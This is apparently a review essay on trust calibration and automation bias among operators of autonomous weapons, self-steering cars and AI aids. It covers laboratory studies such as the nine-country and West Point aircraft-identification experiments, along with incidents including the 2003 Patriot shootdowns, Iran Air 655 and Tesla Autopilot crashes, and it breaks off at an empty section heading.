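# Trust calibration and automation bias among operators of autonomous weapons and other highly autonomous systems

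## The operator's task and the meaning of calibrated trust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it, even when other evidence contradicts it. Trust calibration is the match between how much an operator trusts a machine and how well the machine performs. Both terms come from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and most of the research behind them concerns cockpits, industrial control rooms and laboratory simulations of both. The same problem now faces soldiers who supervise weapons that can pick targets, drivers of cars that steer themselves, and people who hand programming or office work to AI agents (software that carries out a task over many steps). These operators have to decide when to rely on the machine, usually without time to check everything it does. An operator who trusts the machine too much lets its errors through,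 while one who trusts it too little rejects correct output or takes over a job the machine would have done better.

### Approval, veto and limits set in advance

The operator's remaining task depends mainly on when human judgement enters. In the most familiar arrangement, the operator approves each action. A targeting program marks a vehicle on a screen, the operator looks at the image and any other evidence, and nothing happens until the operator agrees. The Pentagon calls such a weapon "semi-autonomous" in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The weapon can "only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected, according to the directive as quoted in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). Academic writers say that the human is "in the loop". The task is common outside the military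 too. Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, describe a hearing examiner who favours parole for a prisoner while the software recommends refusal. The examiner has to accept or override the recommendation, and is responsible for the decision either way.

Supervision with a veto reverses the default, so the system goes ahead unless the operator, who is "on the loop", stops it. As quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the directive counts these operator-supervised weapons as autonomous because, once activated, they can select and engage targets with no further human action. The driver of a self-steering car is in much the same position as the operator. Because doing nothing counts as consent, an operator who has checked and is satisfied looks exactly like one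 who has stopped paying attention.

A third possibility is for the operator to set limits on the area, period and type of target in advance, and then leave the weapon to act within them. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy radar emitters this way since the early 1990s. Just Security reports that in February 2025 Russia fielded a drone, the V2U, which can reportedly select and attack targets with its radio link jammed. All the human judgement comes before launch, so the operator's trust is a forecast about conditions that nobody has seen yet. That forecast can become outdated. In an example from the same article, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the original approval covers attacks on the individual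 tanks. Recognising them is also a different task from the one the operator had in mind.

The hardware does not determine which arrangement applies. Anduril, an American defence company, markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision to engage. Krause (2021), in *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, treats autonomy as a matter of degree that depends on the command relationship, the decisions people delegate and the machine's reliability. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that US policy has no human-in-the-loop requirement, although officials often cite one. The US Department of Defense asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which allows all three arrangements.

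### Trust, reliance and self-confidence

In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust is the operator's belief that the system will do a given task correctly, and their willingness to depend on it. Reliance is what the operator does, such as following the system's output, checking it or overriding it. Self-confidence is the operator's belief in their own ability to do the task without the system. Calibration compares the operator's trust with the system's performance. An operator whose trust exceeds that performance over-trusts the system, and one whose trust falls short of it under-trusts the system.

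Trust can be well calibrated on average and still be of little use. Suppose that a classifier is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 65% of the time in rain, that the two are equally common, and that the operator expects it to be right 80% of the time in any weather. That expectation matches the average exactly, but the operator over-trusts the classifier every time it rains. The operator's trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution, the degree to which trust rises and falls with the system's performance. They add that trust can be more or less specific. It can apply to one function or to the whole machine, and to the present moment or to the machine's long-run record.

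An operator's reliance on automation can change while their trust in it stays the same. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) describes a task that illustrates this. Participants searched an aerial image for a target and could ask for an arrow pointing to it. An automated assistant gave the arrow immediately but was right only 70% of the time, while a human commander's arrow was always right but came after a five-second delay. Someone who knew both figures exactly might well use the automated arrow when hurried and wait for the commander otherwise, without changing their opinion of the automation.

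Trust can also fall without a change in reliance. An air-defence operator who begins to doubt the classifier halfway through a mass attack may keep accepting its output because nobody can sort forty radar tracks by hand. Calibration can get worse even when the operator's trust stays the same. If fog or skipped maintenance makes the system less accurate, a level of trust that was appropriate the day before becomes over-trust.

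Self-confidence is the easiest of these to overlook. An operator who has not done the task manually for months may feel rusty and hand over more of it without trusting the machine any more than before. Self-confidence also need not match skill. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system, although the system's performance was based on their own earlier behaviour and exactly matched theirs.

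"Operator confidence" is a poor thing to measure unless the question specifies whether it means confidence in the system, which increases reliance, or confidence in oneself, which reduces it. In a process-control experiment that John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1994, operators with high self-confidence and low trust tended towards manual control, those with low self-confidence tended towards the automatic controller, and the two attitudes were statistically independent. A rating of eight out of ten could therefore predict either more reliance or less, depending on which kind of confidence the operator had in mind. The distinction also affects the remedy, because an operator who overrides a good system out of distrust needs to see the system's record, while one who does so out of excessive self-confidence probably needs to see their own. At a minimum, a study needs separate questions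 about each, asked at the same moment about the same task.

The word "confidence" is also ambiguous when applied to the machine. Cancro and colleagues found two papers that seem to agree about the effect of showing operators "confidence" information, but one used the term for the system's past performance and the other for how closely the current case resembled the system's training data.

### The feedback loop

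Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a closed loop. It begins when the system performs well or badly in particular conditions and the operator sees some of that performance. How much the operator sees depends on the display and the type of automation. If software highlights possible targets, the operator can compare its highlights with the raw image even while ignoring its advice. An automatic pump controller gives the operator nothing to watch until it is switched on.

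What the operator has seen then changes trust, with a delay. Lee and Moray could describe the change with a first-order differential equation, and their time-series model accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance. The simplest equation of that type is

τ · dT/dt = P − T

where T is trust, P is the performance that the operator observes, on the same scale, and τ is a time constant that differs between people and settings. After a sudden change in P, about 37% of the gap remains when a time τ has passed, and about 5% after 3τ. An operator with a large τ will go on trusting yesterday's machine for some while. Lebiere and colleagues get similar behaviour from a model of memory. Each experience leaves a record of the cues, the choice and the outcome, recent and frequent experiences weigh most, and the operator's expectation is a blend of the records that resemble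 the present case. The estimate of reliability inside the model came out close to the ratings that human participants gave.

Lee and See report that an automated system's worst behaviour affects trust disproportionately, so trust does not simply follow the system's average performance. They also report that a small unpredictable fault can reduce trust more than a large constant one, because operators learn to work around a constant error. When reliability began low and later improved, trust and reliance stayed lower than they would have been without the poor start.

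Trust then affects reliance, along with workload, perceived risk, self-confidence and the effort of engaging the system. Even operators who firmly intend to use the automation may not do so if they have no time to set it up.

An operator's reliance on a system determines what the operator sees of it next, so too much or too little trust can reinforce itself. An operator who distrusts a controller and switches it off gets no evidence that it has improved, which is one reason Lee and See offer for the incomplete recovery of trust after a repair. An operator who trusts it highly checks it less often, misses occasional faults, and so trusts it more. Two operators who start with nearly the same level of trust can therefore end up with one using the machine for everything and the other not using it at all.

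Much of this evidence comes from microworlds, simplified simulations of a plant or a vehicle in which the result of a decision usually appears quickly. A weapon operator may wait days to learn whether the software identified a vehicle correctly, or may never learn. The P in the equation is then only loosely related to accuracy. Trust depends more on other things, including reputation and gossip, which Lee and See list as inputs in their own right. In one experiment they cite, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but a rumour that false alarms were rarer than they really were cancelled the effect.

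### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the two kinds of failure their standard names. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads to lapses in monitoring or biased decisions. It includes acting on a wrong recommendation (a commission error) and failing to act because no alert came (an omission error). Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. They use a third term, abuse, for the automation of functions by designers and managers without regard for the effect on the people who must work with the result. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation failed and whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is the paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers.

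Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which can outnumber true alarms even when a detector is accurate. Suppose a detector catches 99% of real threats and raises a false alarm in only 1% of harmless cases. If one case in a thousand is a real threat, about ten of every eleven alarms will be false. An operator who learns from experience to ignore the detector is responding sensibly to what it usually does, but will also ignore it when the threat is real. Designers make this almost inevitable when they set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the threat is.

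The same workforce can both underuse automated aids and rely on them too much. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, note that both errors are common among operators. A campaign simply to raise trust, or to lower it, is therefore likely to help with one problem and worsen the other.

A bad outcome does not prove misuse. If an operator alone is right 80% of the time, the system is right 90% of the time, and the operator cannot tell which cases the system gets wrong, then the operator does best by following it every time, even though this will produce an error in one case out of ten. Whether reliance was appropriate depends on what the operator could have done instead, which people judging in hindsight tend to overlook.

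### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation reduces the operator's ability. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks", usually watching the system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than normal operation because something is already wrong. But the operator has had less practice than before, because the machine does the routine work.

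Bainbridge argued that operators lose several kinds of competence at once. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while an unpractised one makes it swing back and forth around the target and then cannot tell whether a fault or their own clumsy control is causing the swings. Knowledge that people rarely use becomes hard to recall. Operators also need time to build a picture of what the process is currently doing, so manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. Someone called by an alarm to a system that has been running itself has no such picture. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

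Monitoring the system is no easier. She cites vigilance research for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. If engineers installed the computer because it decides better and faster than a person, the operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

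Bainbridge's paper is a short argument drawn from process plants and flight decks. It reports no experiment, and its half-hour limit on monitoring is too strong as a general rule. Lee and See cite a 1989 study in which operators who only had to monitor caught almost all the failures. People missed failures when they also had other tasks and the automation was highly reliable, which is closer to most real jobs. Later experiments found the same with experienced pilots and with infrequent faults. Bainbridge also suggested a short spell of hands-on control in every shift, which has some support. In a 1996 flight simulation, ten minutes of manual control substantially improved participants' later detection of automation failures.

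Bainbridge's argument applies most strongly to operators who supervise a system and can veto its actions. In the 2012 version of its directive, the US Department of Defense allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend manned bases and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks". People are too slow to counter such attacks manually, and for the same reason a supervisor has little time to notice and stop a wrong engagement. Bainbridge did not think a human takeover was realistic for failures that unfold within seconds. She wanted a reliable automatic response, and if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. For slower failures she recommended frequent simulator practice, but warned that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. She concluded that the systems that fail least often may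 need the largest investment in training, because their operators get the least experience of failure.

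## How automation bias arises and how common it is

The same system can lead an operator into both omission and commission errors. An air-defence operator may overlook a missile because no alarm sounded, and later fire at an airliner because the software labelled it a missile. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment on software that warns of dangerous prescriptions. Participants missed prescribing errors when the software gave no warning, and acted on warnings that were clinically wrong. Correct warnings, however, sharply reduced prescribing errors.

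Most of the figures below concern commission errors because these are easier to study. An experimenter only has to show participants a wrong recommendation and see who follows it. To measure omission errors, the experimenter must let the system miss something and give participants a chance to find it themselves. The omission test is closer to the job of a supervisor who can veto a weapon's actions but relies on alarms to know when to look.

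### Why people stop checking

*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues on people's use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The operator treats the recommendation as if someone had already checked the evidence, and so does not check it. In experiments, fewer prescribers open the relevant drug references when faulty software is advising them than when they work without it, and those who spend less time on the references make more errors of both kinds.

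Checking also takes effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to judge whether a number that an AI had supposedly taken from a company's table of greenhouse gas emissions was correct. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves to control the errors. Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong number as wrong. The others also had to supply the right one, and they objected less often. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of evidence on AI risks, cites this result and the experiment's finding that people with favourable attitudes to AI corrected fewer of its mistakes.

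Participants who had to supply corrections let more wrong numbers through, but they also rejected fewer right ones. They judged 68% of the suggestions correctly, against 66% in the other group, and this difference disappeared in the regression analysis. The extra work made people less likely to object, but no worse at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. Sceptics objected more often to both right and wrong suggestions. That helps when most suggestions are wrong, and four of the seven that counted towards the scores were. With a system that errs once in a hundred cases, the same habit would probably lower their accuracy.

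The difficulty of the check had a much larger effect. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong row or year, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, perhaps because effort could not make up for missing knowledge. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a review of earlier studies, reached a compatible conclusion. It found automation bias among people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis that was hard to verify, as well as among people doing several tasks at once. Many human factors researchers had previously tied the bias to multitasking. A targeting operator can quickly check that a vehicle is at the location shown by the software, but would find it much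 harder to check an inference that the driver is a combatant.

Time pressure has a less consistent effect. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology staff estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for a type of DNA test. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), a participant whose first estimate was correct switched to an incorrect one after seeing an incorrect AI estimate. These switches were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 cases each. But participants relied more on the AI under time pressure, and their average error in these cases rose from 19 to 28 percentage points.

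Few of these errors need have involved anyone simply accepting the AI's answer. Rosbach and colleagues treat the final estimate as a weighted average:

F = (1 − w) · I + w · A

where I is the person's own first estimate, A is the AI's estimate, and w is the weight on the AI. In their regressions the AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. Suppose that a pathologist correctly puts a sample at 20% and the AI puts it at 40%. With a weight of 0.41 the pathologist ends up at about 28%, which is on the wrong side of the threshold although still nearer to the original judgment. A weight of about one half is reasonable for independent, well-intentioned advice, so the average weight is not alarming. The trouble is that participants also moved towards the AI's bad estimates, although less far.

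Some of the 38 reversals behind the 7% figure may be due to the ordinary inconsistency of a person who looks at the same difficult image twice, because nobody repeated the task without the AI. The wider evidence on workload is also mixed. Lyell and Coiera linked automation bias to mental load, but in the prescribing experiment neither harder tasks nor interruptions increased it.

### Why accurate systems get less checking

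A long run of correct output makes checking seem a waste of time. The operator's incentive is easy to write down. A check is worth making if

(1 − a) · d · L > c

where a is the system's accuracy, d is the chance that a check catches an error, L is the cost of letting an error through, and c is the cost of a check. Suppose that a check takes 30 seconds and always works. If the system is wrong once in 20 cases, the operator finds an error for every ten minutes of checking. If it is wrong once in 1,000 cases, finding one takes more than eight hours. When an error could kill someone, L is so large that the check may still be worth making. But the operator's daily experience is of hundreds of checks that find nothing.

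Lyell and Coiera reported that experimental participants made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was constantly highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied between high and low. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, quote this finding and conclude that higher accuracy makes the bias more likely. Their conclusion goes slightly beyond the finding, because the comparison was between steady and varying accuracy, and people using an aid that sometimes performs badly regularly see that it can fail.

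More automation bias also doesn't always lead to more harm. If an aid is wrong in 10% of cases and its operator catches 80% of the errors, 2% of the final decisions are wrong. If a better aid is wrong in 1% of cases and a careless operator catches only 20% of the errors, 0.8% are wrong. The second arrangement is safer as long as the aid stays that accurate, but much more dangerous if the aid becomes far less accurate.

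It is not clear how long such a record has to be. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions either all correct or all wrong, and this had no effect on how participants treated the next seven. Three cases may be too few to change expectations. Short online experiments cannot reproduce the experience of an operator who has watched a system perform well for months.

### Rejecting correct advice

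People also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a system's output when it is correct or when the system is more reliable than their own judgment. Beck and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Berkeley Dietvorst and others in which people rejected an algorithm after seeing it err, even though it outperformed humans overall. An operator who has just seen the software mistake a tractor for a tank may therefore ignore its next identification even if it is correct.

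Reducing automation bias need not increase aversion, since a person who rejects the system's wrong advice may still accept its correct advice. Kahn and colleagues therefore measured bias and aversion separately. This takes care, because an operator who keeps their original answer may distrust the system, be sure of their own judgment, or have agreed with the system from the start.

### The nine-country experiment

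The main evidence on military tasks comes from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024), which reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and several American allies. Participants used the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which part of the aircraft was obscured and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

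After each answer, participants usually received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst. The adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was "still undergoing testing". The researchers randomised all of this, including whether the advice was right. In a control condition, participants received no advice and could not change their answers.

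Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to be in between. They combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into an index from 0 to 1. The predicted chance that a person would switch answers after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% at the top.

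This curve describes reliance, not automation bias as such, because it counts switches towards right and wrong advice together. Someone who switches 25% of the time may be using the advice better than someone who switches 16% of the time. The fall at the top also rests on thin evidence. In the fitted equation, an index score of b changes the log-odds of switching by

1.289b − 1.547b²

which peaks at a score of about 0.42. Three-quarters of the respondents scored below roughly 0.31. For most of them, then, the equation predicts that more background in AI goes with more switching. The figure of 16% corresponds to a score of 1, but nobody in the summary data scored above 0.86, where the same equation gives about 19%. The simple averages, without the equation, do peak earlier, near the middle of the sample. So there is reasonable support for a rise and a levelling off, and much less for the idea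 that real AI experts rely on AI less than novices do.

The better evidence that knowledge of AI matters comes from an appendix that compares helpful with harmful switches. Among people who did poorly in practice, the share of these switches that were helpful rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. Skill at the task mattered too. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores.

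### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 took part for a small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis covers the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer.

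| | Cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Year of survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of easier rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

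Cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the civilians did. They also responded more to how the adviser was described. Across AI and human advisers, cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The civilians' rates were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Relying more on a well-tested adviser would be sensible in real life, but it could not make the cadets more accurate here, because the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random whatever the description.

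Kahn and colleagues treat 44.4% and 45.1% as the two groups' rates of algorithm aversion and conclude that the groups rejected correct advice equally often. But these rates almost certainly include many rounds in which the cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. The advice was correct in about half of the rounds, so a rate of 44.4% across all rounds means that cadets kept their first answer in nearly nine out of ten rounds with correct advice. Cadets who identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice are unlikely to have disagreed with correct advice that often. The rates therefore do not clearly measure how often either group rejected good advice, and they do not support the paper's further claim that aversion was far more common than automation bias.

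### Whether training explains the difference

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including education about AI, made the cadets better calibrated, but say they cannot prove it. Michael Horowitz was more optimistic in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), saying the result suggests that training to reduce automation bias "could be effective". He added that cadets' training is probably not representative of the average in the military.

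The experiment did not test training, because it did not compare cadets assigned to a course with cadets assigned to none, or the same cadets before and after a course. West Point selects its students, and they differed from the civilians in many ways besides their education there. The cadets were 72% men, compared with 43% of the civilians, and more of them studied science or engineering. They attended an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. Future officers may also take an aircraft identification task more seriously than people filling in an online survey.

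The three years between the surveys make the comparison less reliable. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and by 2025 many students had seen chatbots give confident wrong answers. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task does not depend on technology and that the average person's knowledge of AI had changed little. But the average person is a poor guide to a 22-year-old university student, and Kahn and colleagues themselves attribute some of the cadets' higher scores on AI background to greater exposure to AI since 2022.

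The difference in practice performance may be the most serious problem. There were only two possible answers, so the civilians' 52% was about what guessing would produce. Someone who is guessing has little reason to keep their answer when an adviser that might know better disagrees, but a cadet who is usually right has good reason to. Some of the cadets' apparently better calibration to AI may therefore just be skill at recognising aircraft.

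There are two replies to this. Only a person whose first answer was right can switch to a wrong one, so the cadets probably had more chances to make this error, yet they made it less often. The difference also remained in a regression that adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and AI background. But five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, so adjusting for practice scores cannot remove the whole effect of skill.

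The same regression weakens the case that AI education in particular protected the cadets, because neither AI background nor attitudes to AI predicted who followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues also argue that the cadets start further along the nine-country curve towards good calibration. But their average AI background was 0.41, which is almost exactly where switching peaks on the fitted equation. This comparison is rough because the two papers weight the index differently. Broader military training in making decisions could still explain the cadets' results, as could selection, motivation or skill.

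Even if training explains the result, that explanation would apply only to commission errors. Participants in the control condition gave one answer and moved on, so the experiment could not show whether cadets miss threats that the software fails to report. The cadets' 3.9% is also based on only 20 errors. A stronger test would randomly assign cadets to training, including training with deliberate system failures, and then measure both kinds of error.

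### Experts and laypeople

Much of the research on automation bias uses online workers doing tasks that mean little to them. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, looked at 13 studies of people working with AI advice. They count nine that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the studies with bias used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with relevant expertise but gave them tasks unlike their own work. Where experts did a realistic version of their own job, three studies found much weaker evidence of bias and four found little or none. (The breakdown of the nine adds up to ten, so the tally is approximate.)

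Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that many participants had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. That is plausible, but motivation alone does not seem to be enough, since Beck and colleagues' bonus payments did not help. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) told some participants in a personnel selection task that they were responsible for the decision, and told others that the system could make errors. Participants told they were responsible spent an average of 55 seconds on one set of detailed information, compared with 48 seconds in the control group and 74 seconds among those warned about errors. Individuals varied so much that these differences are only suggestive, but the warning seems to have prompted more checking than responsibility did.

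Experts' knowledge also makes checking easier, and this may matter more than their motivation. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, pathologists gave the AI's estimate less weight if they had more years of experience or had been more confident in their own unaided estimates. But confidence while using the AI was associated with greater reliance on it, so an operator's confidence in a decision may come from the machine.

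Expertise does not appear to prevent automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

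These were experts reading the kind of image they read at work, so they are a serious exception to Ziadeh and Knoche's pattern. The setting was still artificial, because the suggestions were simulated and almost a third of those after the introduction were wrong, far more than a hospital should tolerate. The comparison is also between right and wrong suggestions, so it does not show how the radiologists would have done alone. Even so, the very experienced readers got more than half of their ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomised study in which physicians using an advanced language model also showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses.

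The rates in these studies are hard to compare because they use different denominators. Rosbach and colleagues' 7% is a share of all assessments made with AI, most of which gave no chance to make the error, while the radiologists' figures cover only cases with wrong suggestions. The cadets' error rate is 3.9% or 8.3%, depending on the denominator. To estimate how often its operators would follow a wrong identification, a military needs to know how often they follow wrong recommendations in a realistic task and how often the system is wrong in the field.

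Expertise gives little protection against automation bias when there is no time to use it or nothing independent to check the system against. Experienced weapon operators should have some of the advantages of experts doing their own work, since they know the task and have strong reasons to care about the result. But an operator under attack may have only seconds and no evidence beyond what the system displays, while a radiologist can usually look at the image for longer or ask a colleague.

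## What shootdowns, targeting errors and car crashes show

Operators in real incidents are doing their own jobs with lives at stake, which few laboratory experiments can reproduce. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) therefore studies the problem through cases involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and American air defence. But a person who acted on a machine's wrong output did not necessarily trust the machine too much. The data may have been wrong in a way that nobody on duty could see, or the rules may have left little choice. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what the system showed, what else the operator knew and how long the operator had to decide. Investigators could establish most of this for the older shootdowns and some car crashes, but the public evidence on recent military AI comes largely from anonymous sources.

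### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew. The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars. The battery's crew sent an electronic identification query and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

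The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, whose findings the British Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found that the crew had trusted the Patriot system too much. Their training had taught them to react quickly and to trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. But the board also criticised the classification criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew had no easy way to check with anyone else. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

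Whether waiting was reasonable depends on how likely a real missile was. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in a region with some 60 Patriot units. If the computers misclassified an aircraft on only one sortie in 10,000, they would produce about four false missiles. Iraq's air force did not fly during the invasion, so almost every anti-radiation missile on a Patriot screen was likely to be false. A crew on the fourth day of the war could hardly have worked this out, but the people who wrote the engagement rules had a better chance of doing so.

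A Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), batteries had been keeping their launchers on standby as a precaution after the loss of the Tornado. A headquarters then saw what looked like a ballistic missile and ordered a battery to bring its launchers to "ready". Nobody gave an order to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The operators did not accept a recommendation, and they had no time to reject one. They had lost track of what the system would do next, and keeping the launchers on standby had helped to hide it.

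The task force blamed unreliable electronic identification, poor sharing of data between units and a largely automatic way of operating, in which crews learned to trust the software. It wanted operators to have more control. The record therefore supports the view that over-trust was one cause of the Tornado's loss. But the Army had taught its crews to trust the software, and to act more cautiously they would have needed better rules and a working link to someone with a wider view.

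### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only half of the common claim that the crew disbelieved a computer that was right, which would make this the reverse of the Patriot cases.

The ship's Aegis combat system had correct data on the airliner. Its recordings show the aircraft climbing steadily in a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian identification code. Fogarty's team concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain, Will Rogers, might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. But members of his crew told him that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. He decided to fire less than four minutes after first hearing of a possible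 threat, while *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats.

The crew believed the airliner was an F-14 because one operator read a military identification code from his equipment. He had probably left its range setting on Bandar Abbas, the airliner's departure airport, so that it picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Another crew member then reported that the altitude was falling, although the recordings show it rising. Fogarty's team suspected stress and an "unconscious distortion of data" to fit what the crew already believed. The team did not find that anyone had looked at the correct altitude and dismissed it as a computer error.

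The displays made this mistake easier. The large screens in front of the captain did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so an operator had to compare successive numbers on a small readout. The investigators recommended adding that information to the large screens. Later analysts have suggested that an operator may have read another aircraft's altitude. The airliner's track number changed during its approach, and the old number passed to an American aircraft that was descending elsewhere. Typing in the old number would have brought up that aircraft's altitude.

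The crew gave too much weight to one reading from their equipment and too little to another, and the captain relied on his crew, so under-trust is a poor description of what happened. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a closer description, summarising the later investigations as blaming human error by overwhelmed personnel. Encouraging the crew to trust Aegis more would not have corrected the range setting or made the altitude trend easier to see.

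### Tesla's Autopilot and the monitoring driver

Autopilot keeps a Tesla in its lane and at a set speed, while the driver is supposed to watch the road and be ready to take over. On 23 March 2018, Walter Huang was driving to work in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot on when his Model X steered out of its lane and hit the end of a concrete barrier, killing him. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2020 that the car began to leave its lane about six seconds before the crash, then accelerated from 62 to 71 miles per hour. The car gave no collision warning, and Huang neither braked nor steered. A game was active on his phone.

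The NTSB attributed the crash to Autopilot's limitations, Huang's distraction and his overreliance on the system. But Huang had already told his family that the car veered towards that barrier, and recorded data showed that he had corrected similar movements there on earlier trips. If a researcher had asked him how well Autopilot handled that junction, he might have given a low and fairly accurate rating, yet he still relied on it heavily. Perhaps his earlier corrections had made him confident that he would notice in time, though nobody can know that. Measuring his trust in Autopilot at that spot would probably not have predicted the crash.

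The same pattern appears in a larger set of crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, analysed 467 crashes in an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that it closed in April 2024. In 211 of them, the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle ahead even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. These drivers were not watching closely enough, but crash data cannot show what they believed about the car. Tesla's design choices were also partly at fault, as bad rules can be. The regulator concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, considering how much of the driving it let them hand over.

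### Lavender and the choice of threshold

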